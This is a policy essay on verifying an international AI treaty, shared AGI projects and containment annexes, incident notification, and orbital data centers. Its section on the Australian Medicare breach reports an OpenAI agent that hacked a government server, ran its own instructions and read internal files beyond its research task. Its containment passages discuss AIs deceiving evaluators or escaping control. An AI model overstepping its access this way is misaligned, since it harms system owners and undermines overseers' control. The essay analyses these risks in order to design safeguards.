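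A large secret site would leave traces. According to Scher, 500,000 H100s would use as much electricity as 500,000 homes. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but the site would still use as much as a city. Satellites could show the construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies could compare the images with electricity and customs records. This evidence wouldn't prove that a building contains AI chips, since other industries also use a lot of power.

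A government with enough evidence could ask for a challenge inspection. The inspectors would arrive too late to stop a run that took 3.5 hours, but they could still find the chips before anyone used them for another run. The host might refuse because the building really was a secret military site. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI data centers away from other sensitive equipment. A host that had followed this advice would have less excuse to refuse, so a refusal would be better evidence of cheating.

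*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a co-author of the plan, gives the team's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, or 250,000 H100-equivalents out of 50 million. The author suspects an American project could divert about as much. Such a project could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within three hours, but it would need many more runs and experiments to overtake everyone else. The inspections are meant to prevent it from doing so, or from coming close enough to make the other countries abandon the deal, but the author still puts that risk at around 20 percent.

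### Interviews and whistleblowers

Chip inspections can't detect someone working out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, so checking compliance with the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose depends on what people reveal. Inspectors could keep a list of specialists, interview some of them every year about where they worked and on what, and compare their answers with employment records. A sudden stop in publications can also point to secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

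Large projects are harder to keep secret because more people might talk. If 500 people work on a banned project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99 percent. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 39 percent. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but a government could frighten them all at once by threatening their families.

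Protecting whistleblowers could matter more than hiring more inspectors. A treaty could give researchers a confidential way to contact foreign inspectors and offer asylum to those who use it and their families. The host government might call this spying, as Iran did when the United States offered rewards for information on Iran's nuclear program, so the parties would have to agree in advance that reporting a violation is legal everywhere.

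Harack and colleagues like these methods because governments could set them up fairly quickly, but they don't think an agreement should depend on them alone. People lie, make mistakes and know secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. For the same reason, Scher calls the research ban a weak point of his own plan. An interviewer may learn that someone works on "efficient software" and still not know whether the work is forbidden.

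### Would inspectors steal secrets?

Governments may fear the inspections more than they fear cheating, because an inspector who learns how a rival's best model works could save their own country months of research. The sealed computers described above are meant to prevent this, but they would have to leak almost nothing. A computer that leaked 1,000 bits a second would take more than 250 years to leak a model with a trillion one-byte weights, but only 80 seconds to leak a 10-kilobyte description of a new algorithm.

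Kokotajlo suggested a stricter arrangement to 80,000 Hours. Chinese auditors would bring a device carrying their own AI systems to an American data center. These would search the company's activity and report only whether it had broken a rule, and the device would then be destroyed. American auditors would do the same in China. He says the technology doesn't exist yet. The verdict would also be hard to appeal, because the accused company couldn't see how the other country's AI had reached it.

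Military data centers are even harder to check, because inspectors could pass their locations to a rival's air force. Harack and colleagues want researchers to study data centers built inside shipping containers. Inspectors would check and seal a container, and the army could then move it somewhere secret while the monitoring continued. This is still only a research topic, but it might let the parties verify how many chips an army has without knowing where they are.

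### How much trust remains

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling any of this "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He adds that, according to Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet. He is right on both points, though nuclear safeguards depend on similar kinds of trust and have still worked in most countries. Harack and colleagues would reduce the problem by running two independent systems, one based on features in the chips and the other on network devices, so that a cheat would have to defeat both.

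Friedman also objects that monitoring can show that a state has broken the rules, but can't give it a reason to keep them when its leaders or its relative power change. This objection is harder to answer with better equipment.

Critics also worry that a secret project could benefit from other people's discoveries. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much progress would leak under three levels of openness:

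| Arrangement | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all their training code and algorithms | 38 percent | 90 percent |
| Isolated auditors see everything and publish edited reports | 24 percent | 40 percent |
| Isolated auditors send out only an occasional yes or no | 7 percent | 0 percent |

The percentages are one person's judgments, but the trade-off is real. Plan A accepts the leaks under the first arrangement and argues that a secret project would have too few chips to make good use of what it learned. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement agrees, estimating that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Another commenter expects someone to find a method that doesn't need that much compute.

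If dangerous AI could be built with much less compute, counting chips would no longer be enough, because a project could fit into a cluster too small for inspectors to find. If published methods needed less compute every year, inspectors might anticipate the problem and could then lower the limits. But they would get no such warning of a method its inventors kept secret.

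## Building and containing advanced AI in shared facilities

Inspection would be easier if developers could build the most capable AI only at a few sites supervised by several governments, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Baruch Plan applied the same reasoning to uranium plants in 1946. Governments would have to agree on who owns the sites, who votes on what happens there, and how to contain a dangerous system.

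### How CERN and Intelsat divided the votes

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model for a shared AI project. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) includes it among its institutional analogies. Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council, though richer members pay more. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. These terms would suit a laboratory for safety research, but they would suit a project close to superintelligence much less well, because publishing its results could be disastrous. The United States would also be unlikely to pay for most of the chips in return for one vote among many.

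Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends a less familiar precedent. Intelsat was an international organization that owned the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in August 1964. Members invested capital, paid to use the satellites and shared the returns. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

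Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 percent. New members could take no more than 17 percent in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion as they joined. According to Forethought, this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent. (A cut of 17 percent would actually take 60.1 to 49.9, so the starting share was probably nearer 61.)

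The United States still couldn't decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra votes needed for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 percent. The Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

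The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US share at 40 percent, regardless of how much it used the system, and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. COMSAT handed over management by 1979. Intelsat later lost business to undersea cables and rival satellites, and its members privatized it in 2001.

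Forethought's two main lessons from this history are that a leading country can gain from sharing a technology it could have built alone, and that a small group can agree quickly if it leaves the hardest questions for later. Intelsat took two years to negotiate and had satellites covering every inhabited continent by 1969.

Intelsat's founders were allies. The United States kept the talks out of the United Nations partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would stall them. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. A second satellite network did little harm, but a second superintelligence project would mean the race was continuing. Forethought accepts that AI's military uses would make sharing harder and that a narrow membership would be easier to arrange. But a narrow membership would leave out China, the most important country to include in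 a treaty meant to stop a race between China and the United States.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a draft treaty. It is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is unusually specific. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included mainly because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan does too, but the draft excludes it from the founders to make China more likely to join. China could buy a stake as an ordinary member.

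The project Forethought proposes would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it could get far enough ahead of competitors to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought admits that this would bring AGI sooner. A government that doubts anyone can control AGI should see this as a serious drawback, because the project would reach the danger earlier in the hope of handling it better.

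| Organization | How members vote | US share | Who does the technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | One vote per country | None, as it isn't a member | CERN and visiting scientists |
| Intelsat, 1964 | By expected use | 60.1 percent, with a floor of 50.5 | Contractors hired by COMSAT |
| Intelsat, 1973 | By use, with one vote per country in the assembly | At most 40 percent | Contractors, with Intelsat taking over management |
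| Intelsat for AGI (proposed) | By investment | 52 percent | One or more AI companies |

In the proposed Intelsat for AGI, the eight founders other than the United States would share 15 percent of the equity. The draft reserves 10 percent for countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack members or train very large models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

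The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check than it looks. Companies could own equity without voting rights. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the treaty divided the votes among the countries holding the other 77 percent, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, just enough to win a major vote alone. The only remaining check would be the founders' consent, which is in the proposal's outline but not in the draft treaty's voting rule. Drafters should add the consent requirement to the treaty or fix the US vote at 52 percent, regardless of who buys the remaining equity.

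### MAGIC and an organization to control compute

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an earlier and stricter proposal. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban training above a compute limit everywhere else. The paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Governments would require cloud companies to enforce the ban and would control exports of AI chips to countries that did not join.

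MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was among the strongest in 2023. They would try to build equally capable versions that were provably safe, and move on to stronger ones only if they succeeded. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for new discoveries. Since nobody knows how to prove that a large language model is safe, MAGIC might spend years on its first step. During that time it would work much like a halt, except that its laboratory could continue doing research.

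The consortium would start with narrow products, such as medical discoveries, and share them with every member. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that putting all the research in one place could slow it down, because different groups tend to try different ideas. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though it would be harder to secure. They expect governments to join for a share of the benefits and a say in how AI develops, but they don't say how voting would work, and they leave aside whether a global ban is politically feasible.

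They also cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that a large project can keep secrets. Most of the public knew nothing about it, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the project passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most.

A 2026 proposal would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), which would control most of the compute used to run frontier AI as well as the compute used to train it. The organization would start with existing data centers and gradually move the work to a few monitored sites. Its executive would resemble the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 could make binding decisions about member countries' coal and steel industries. Countries would use the organization's AI for approved purposes, on chips that the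 organization tracked. Quotas would divide the compute by population and need, so that the country now leading in AI didn't keep most of it.

Controlling inference would close a gap in MAGIC's limits, because a trained model can do a lot of harm without further training. It would also be much harder to arrange. Most AI chips belong to organizations other than the best-known AI companies, so the IOCCR would have to deal with a large number of owners. Many would have no interest in building superintelligence and would object to losing control of their hardware.

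### Who controls the only project

A single project would end the race among its members, but whoever captured it would have no competitor to restrain them. A government might seize the data centers in its territory, or the project's managers might use its AI to keep themselves in charge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead recommends spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and ensuring that many parties keep access to frontier AI.

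Forethought also worries that an international project would concentrate power, but it tentatively favors one because it expects the alternatives to concentrate power too. A project run by the United States alone would have fewer outside checks, and private companies would have less reason to slow down. A UN-led project would be more legitimate, but Forethought thinks it would be less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. The argument is weakest against private development, since companies would at least compete with each other, and Forethought says that well-regulated private development is the alternative that most makes it doubt its preference.

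Its draft offers several safeguards. Half the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut down the data centers. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. These measures are aimed mainly at the United States, the member most able to take over the project. They are less reassuring because nobody has built and tested them at this scale.

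A large enough minority of the IOCCR's member states, perhaps 30 percent, could vote to switch off computing facilities or pause development. The organization's leaders would serve fixed terms and could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as safety research and defense. It would build its data centers far from cities so that states could attack them if the organization itself went wrong. Relying on missile strikes as a safeguard isn't very reassuring, but the minority vote is a useful idea.

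Suppose there are ten members, each with a 10 percent chance of wanting to stop a safe project and a 60 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous one.

| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping a safe project | Chance of stopping a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7 percent | 99 percent |
| 6 of 10 | 0.01 percent | 63 percent |
| 10 of 10 | Almost zero | 0.6 percent |

The low threshold looks better because a missed danger could cause permanent harm, while a needless pause wastes some time and money. The figures are based on governments judging independently, which allies often don't do. A minority of governments could also threaten to stop the project to win concessions on other issues. The treaty could discourage this by making a pause expire after a few weeks unless independent evaluators found a reason to extend it.

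A shared facility should require many votes to start dangerous work but only a few to stop it. The Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose would at first consist of the United States and China and would act by unanimous consensus. Unanimity is a cautious rule for approving dangerous work but a reckless one for stopping it, because a single member could keep the work going.

### What a containment annex would require

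The treaty would need an annex setting out how the facility contains its AI. The members could then update the technical details without renegotiating the treaty, as the space station partners can with their list of modules. At a minimum, the annex would cover the following:

| Requirement | What the annex would demand |
|---|---|
| Protection of weights | The facility keeps the weights on registered machines, and no single government or company can unlock them. |
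| Limited outside connections | The AI has no internet access. Staff review everything that leaves the facility and keep to a daily limit. |
| Vetted staff | Governments jointly clear everyone who has access and repeat the checks regularly. |
| Consent of more than one party | At least two governments approve any larger training run, new tools for the AI, movement of the weights, or release. |
| Independent evaluation | Evaluators whom the project doesn't choose or pay test each system before release. |
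| Tested shutdown | Operators regularly practice shutting down the whole facility while foreign inspectors watch. |
| A rule for stopping work | Certain findings stop the work automatically, and restarting takes more votes than stopping did. |

MAGIC's facility would be isolated from the internet and protected by guards, video surveillance and biometric locks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and promise not to work on similar AI after leaving. These conditions would put off some good researchers, whom a safety project can't easily spare. But Forethought expects some people to accept strict security more readily if the project were under international control and no single country owned the result.

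The limit on outside connections would also restrict how many people could use the AI. Suppose 10,000 scientists outside the facility each receive a million bytes of the AI's work a day, roughly the length of a long book. That comes to 10 billion bytes a day, enough to transfer a model with a trillion one-byte weights in 100 days, so a limit that high would do little alone to protect the weights. With only 100 scientists, the limit could be low enough that the same transfer would take 27 years. A tightly contained AI can therefore help a small research team but can't serve the public, which weakens the promise to share its benefits. Members would probably have to settle for sharing discoveries that people had checked.

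"Release" should also cover internal use. The annex should require an evaluation before the AI does any work outside the test area, including work on its successor.

A stopping rule works best if the members write it before they have a result they want to keep. It could require work to stop if the AI deceived its evaluators, tried to reach an outside system or exceeded the capabilities the members had approved. The project's staff shouldn't decide whether any of these has happened, because they would have spent years and a great deal of money on the system.

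No containment scheme has been tested on a superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists. Tests on weaker systems can show whether the locks, procedures and shutdown work, but not whether they would contain a system far more capable than their designers. Scott Alexander, who supports Plan A, expects its containment to fail against a superintelligence. The annex should therefore also limit how capable a system the facility may build.

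### How space agencies would contain samples from Mars

Space agencies have already written containment rules for something nobody has encountered. Rock from Mars could conceivably contain living microbes, and nobody knows whether they would harm life on Earth. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a planetary protection policy that gives practical content to the ban on "harmful contamination" in the Outer Space Treaty. It sorts missions into five categories:

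| Category | Typical mission | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| I | To a body that can tell us little about the origin of life | None |
| II | To the Moon or Venus | Records of the mission and its plans |
| III | Past or around Mars | Clean assembly and a low risk of crashing there |
| IV | Landing on Mars | Strict limits on microbes aboard |
| V | Returning to Earth from anywhere | Containment if the body might harbor life |

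An advanced AI facility would have to hold the AI in and keep thieves out. Laboratories for samples from Mars have a similar double task. Planetary protection rules place these samples in the "restricted" part of Category V. The spacecraft must seal them in a container that can survive the landing, and it may not bring back anything else that has touched Mars unless the mission has sterilized it. On Earth, scientists open the container in a laboratory that keeps Martian material in and terrestrial microbes out. Such a laboratory is hard to build because laboratories for dangerous germs usually keep the air pressure low so that leaks flow inward, while clean rooms keep it high so that dirt stays out.

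Scientists can send a rock sample to ordinary laboratories only after sterilizing it or testing it for life and biological hazards. Heat or radiation can kill microbes and leave much of the rock's chemistry intact. AI has no good equivalent of sterilization, because nobody knows how to remove an AI's dangerous abilities with the same confidence while keeping the useful ones.

The approval process is easier to copy. COSPAR's policy calls for reviews before launch, before the spacecraft leaves Mars and before it commits to entering Earth's atmosphere, all points at which the mission can still stop. An AI project could hold its reviews before training, before the AI gets any tools and before release. A single review at the end would come after people had already been exposed to the risk.

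COSPAR can't give or refuse permission. Its policy is voluntary, and each space agency reviews its own missions. In the United States, NASA has a planetary protection officer, and decisions that could have large-scale environmental effects can go to the White House under a 1977 presidential directive. Other countries can ask to be consulted under the Outer Space Treaty but can't veto the landing, even though contamination could spread to them. An AI agreement should go further by giving at least one other government a vote.

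Agencies have also bent their rules when containment was inconvenient. NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts for 21 days after they left the Moon in 1969. But it let them out of their capsule in the Pacific, although it could have lifted the capsule onto the recovery ship with the hatch shut. Opening the hatch at sea could have let any lunar microbes escape. The lapse did no harm because the Moon turned out to be lifeless, but nobody knew that at the time.

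COSPAR has even less influence over private missions. NASA can require its partners and contractors to follow the policy, but a company flying without NASA has to follow it only if its own government requires it. In April 2019, a privately built Israeli lander crashed on the Moon. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American nonprofit, later revealed that it had put on board thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions, without telling the lander's operators. COSPAR asks for little more than paperwork on missions to the Moon, which is useless if it omits the cargo. A company could just as easily omit a risky experiment from its report to an AI regulator, so the annex would have to bind companies through national licenses, with penalties for omissions.

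No mission has yet brought samples back from Mars, though China plans to launch one around 2028. COSPAR's strictest rules, which are for such samples, are therefore as untested as the containment of superintelligence. But biologists have decades of experience with dangerous microbes, which don't plan ways to escape as a superintelligence might.

### Reporting accidents after Chernobyl

When containment fails, other countries need to know quickly. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it came into force that October.

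The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The state where it happens must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then promptly send information that would help them limit the damage, such as the likely cause, the weather and radiation measurements. Each party names a contact point that must be available at all times. The duty also covers accidents at privately operated facilities, because it applies to facilities under a state's jurisdiction or control.

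The wording has gaps. It requires states to report accidents "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the state that had the accident judges whether it could affect other states. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional. But states had a strong reason to accept the convention, because after Forsmark, any government that stayed silent about an accident could expect its neighbors to detect the radiation within days.

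### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An AI accident may leave no trace that neighboring countries can detect. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The Australian government learned of the hack in September, when OpenAI sent an email.

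Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the Medicare server, read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

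The agent wasn't in a containment facility, and one with no internet access would have prevented the breach. But even a contained project needs a plan for accidents, and the process of notifying Australia failed at almost every stage. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

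According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog's summary of press reports, OpenAI has said it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". When an agent finds a vulnerability in somebody else's server, telling the owner quickly should come before completing the investigation, because the owner can start fixing the vulnerability without knowing why the agent found it. Wanting complete information first is still understandable.

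The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticized the government's own procedures, which agencies had designed for malicious hackers rather than a research agent that went too far. The review considered the direct damage less important than what the incident revealed about Australia's preparedness, and expected more similar incidents.

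### A draft duty to notify

A treaty could adapt the nuclear convention to AI accidents with six rules:

1. **Search:** A developer checks the records of every AI agent with outside access within seven days of each run.
2. **First notice:** Within 24 hours of finding good reason to suspect that its AI entered a system without permission or escaped its limits, the developer tells its own government and the system's owner. It does not wait for a full investigation.
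3. **Notice between governments:** The developer's government informs the affected government within another 24 hours, through a contact point that somebody staffs at all times. It keeps trying until it gets an acknowledgment.
4. **Contents:** The notice gives the time, the systems involved, what the AI did, whether the danger continues and what the owner should do first.
5. **Updates:** The developer reports new findings every three days until the danger is over and sends a full account within 30 days.
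6. **Evidence:** The developer preserves the records and lets the affected country's experts examine them in confidence.

Applied to the Medicare breach, these rules would have changed the dates as follows:

| Event | What happened | Latest date under the draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 19 June |
| OpenAI finds the breach | By 12 August | 26 June |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia | 10 September | 27 June |
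| Senior Australian officials learn of it | About 19 September | 28 June |

The search rule makes the biggest difference, because 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email had passed by the time OpenAI recorded the breach. A deadline of 24 hours from discovery would have brought the email forward by only 28 days. The nuclear convention doesn't need a search rule, because plant operators usually know when a reactor has had a serious accident.

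Developers would need automated tools to search billions of runs in a week, and these tools would miss some incidents and raise many false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one run in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms. People would have to review the flagged runs before the developer notified anyone. Governments could ask for a monthly summary of failed attempts, but an agent that got into somebody else's system should always trigger an immediate notice, even if it did no damage. California's and New York's laws define a critical incident so narrowly that they would often not require this notice.

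Companies might search less thoroughly for incidents if every discovery led to a fine. The treaty could protect developers from penalties for reporting on time, while leaving them liable for the damage, and reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment. Governments would probably demand an exemption for military AI, as they did for nuclear weapons. If they got one, the treaty should still require notice when a military system accidentally gets into another country's civilian networks. A government would be reluctant to send that notice, since it might reveal a spying operation, but silence could lead the other side to mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and China could send such notices through their new channel for AI incidents.

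Australia is planning its own AI rules without waiting for a treaty. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory reporting of AI security breaches, independent checks of frontier models and a new safety regulator (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The government also plans "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The rules would apply to AI companies operating in Australia, which gives the government some leverage over OpenAI. A smaller country where OpenAI does little business would have less leverage, so it would gain more from a treaty that made the US government responsible for passing on the warning.

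## AI computers in orbit and on the Moon

The inspections and shared facilities described so far are designed for AI chips on Earth. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to put up to a million data-center satellites in orbit, where no treaty gives inspectors a right to visit.

### What companies plan to launch

The deadlines for Starmind, SpaceX's system of orbital data centers, are one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive both the deadlines and the usual bond (FCC, 2026, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers*). The FCC set deadlines but required no bond (Canales, 2026, *Starmind*), so SpaceX would lose little by never building most of the satellites.

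SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity a year. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) and *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) describe its rivals' plans. About 15,000 active satellites of all kinds were in orbit in May 2026.

| Project | Planned satellites | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 | Licensed in November 2026 |
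| Starcloud (US) | 88,000 | Application filed, one test satellite launched |
| Blue Origin's Project Sunrise | 51,600 | Application filed |
| Google and Planet's Project Suncatcher | 81 in a reference design | First launches planned for 2027 |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation (China) | 2,800 | 12 launched |
| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology (China) | 16 | Planned |

The Three-Body satellites have already run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia institute NSDPI, describes the project as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy. Such a role would make China less willing to let foreigners inspect the project.

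SpaceX was more cautious with investors, warning them that orbital data centers rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't mean that SpaceX expects to fail.

Small-scale training in orbit has already happened. According to The Next Web, Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and trained a language model on its satellite the following month. Starcloud planned to launch a 200-kilowatt satellite in October 2026. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, so that satellite could power about 140. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows only 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At realistic speeds, 140 chips would reach the draft's ban threshold of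 10²⁴ FLOP in under seven months.

### The cost depends on Starship

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) concludes that whether orbital data centers can compete on cost depends almost entirely on how reusable SpaceX can make Starship, its largest rocket. Solar panels in the right orbit get nearly constant sunlight and produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on Earth. But launching them cost about $1,500 a kilogram in early 2026. The table gives Forethought's estimates of what a gigawatt of computing would cost over five years if launches became cheaper.

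| Use of Starship | Launch price per kg | Cost of a gigawatt in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Booster flies 10 times, upper stage once | About $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Both stages fly 10 times | About $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Both stages fly 25 times | About $50 | $30.3 billion |

A data center on Earth with a grid connection would cost $37.6 billion. The two cheaper rows also assume lighter computers. SpaceX's smaller Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times, so 10 flights is plausible, but when Forethought wrote, SpaceX had never flown the same Starship upper stage twice.

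Other estimates are less favorable. Canales, who used to work for a satellite company that opposed the license, reviewed four cost models that put computing in orbit at roughly 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that the satellites could compete only if building and launching them together cost at most $250 to $1,000 a kilogram. Falcon 9's launch price alone is at least 3.4 times that limit.

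Launch capacity is also far too low for SpaceX's goal. Regulators have cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought estimates could carry half a gigawatt of computing. With the same amount of computing per launch, 100 gigawatts a year would take 29,000 launches, or about 80 a day. SpaceX expects to need "thousands", so it must be counting on much lighter satellites.

Cooling a satellite looks easier than launching it. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. Forethought calculates that a panel at 20°C can shed 633 watts per square meter, so a 200-kilowatt satellite would need about 316 square meters of radiator. Turyshev's base case implies 500 square meters. Either is feasible, though no one has flown radiators as light as Forethought assumes at this scale. In *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found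 that heat and available energy limited how much computing a smaller Chinese test satellite could do.

Radiation may be a bigger problem for Starmind than for its rivals. Google's AI chips survived about 20 times the radiation they would receive in five years at 550 km, although their memory began to behave irregularly at 2.7 times that five-year dose. At 800 to 1,000 km, Forethought expects chips to start degrading within one or two years, even with shielding. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) includes a representative layout in which about half the satellites would orbit above 940 km.

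Repairs are impractical, so failed chips would accumulate. If 9 percent of working chips failed each year, as in one of Meta's clusters on Earth, 38 percent would have failed after five years.

Slow links between satellites make it harder to train models in orbit than to run finished ones. Today's commercial laser links carry up to about 100 billion bits a second. At that speed, satellites would need 80 seconds to exchange one full update to a model with a trillion one-byte weights, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. Google's satellites would fly within about a kilometer of each other, which might cut that time to four seconds.

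Forethought doesn't expect orbital data centers to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks they could account for much of the computing capacity companies build later in the 2030s. Treaty drafters therefore have a few years before there is much to regulate. Starship is a convenient place to start because it is the only rocket close to making large orbital data centers affordable, and its competitors are several years behind.

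### Whose law applies to a satellite

Suppose a company from country A operates a satellite that is registered in A, launches from country B, and runs a model owned by a firm in country C.

Under the Outer Space Treaty, A must authorize and supervise the satellite. B licenses the launch. C's role is less clear. Its firm may control the model from an office at home, but C could argue that renting a computer isn't a space activity, and the treaty doesn't settle the question. Other countries get no vote, even if the satellite affects them. For example, Boucher (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones.

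A has jurisdiction over the satellite and can order the company to switch it off. C can punish its own firm and seize any copy of the model in its territory. B has little control once the satellite has left. A country that hosts a ground station could cut the satellite's connection to it, but a satellite linked to Starlink could send its data to a station in another country.

Who pays depends on what goes wrong. In these examples, the harm is to country D:

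| Harm to D | Who pays under today's treaties |
|---|---|
| The satellite falls on a house | A and B, whether or not anyone was careless. D can claim the full amount from either. |
| The satellite hits one of D's satellites | A or B, if D can prove that it, or people it answers for, were at fault. |
| The model breaks into a hospital's computers | Probably neither. D's victims could sue the companies in national courts. |

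In the hospital case, D would have to argue that the satellite caused the damage, even though software did, and that lost data counts as lost property. If D won, B could owe compensation for damage done by a model that somebody uploaded years after the launch. An AI agreement should make A and C liable for what the model does, since A can turn off the computer and C can regulate the model's owner. B would remain liable for physical damage caused by the satellite.

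National AI laws should also state that they apply in orbit. SpaceX told the FCC that US environmental law doesn't cover "operations solely in space". An AI developer could try the same argument about a training run in orbit.

### The missing right to visit

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty would let other countries visit a company's AI computers on the Moon, but not those in orbit. Extending the article to satellites wouldn't be enough. Forethought notes that companies could build satellites without docking ports or external data connections, which would make it harder to steal a model but would also keep inspectors out. The United States, China and Russia are developing spacecraft that can approach satellites to inspect or disable them, so an operator might mistake an inspection for an attack.

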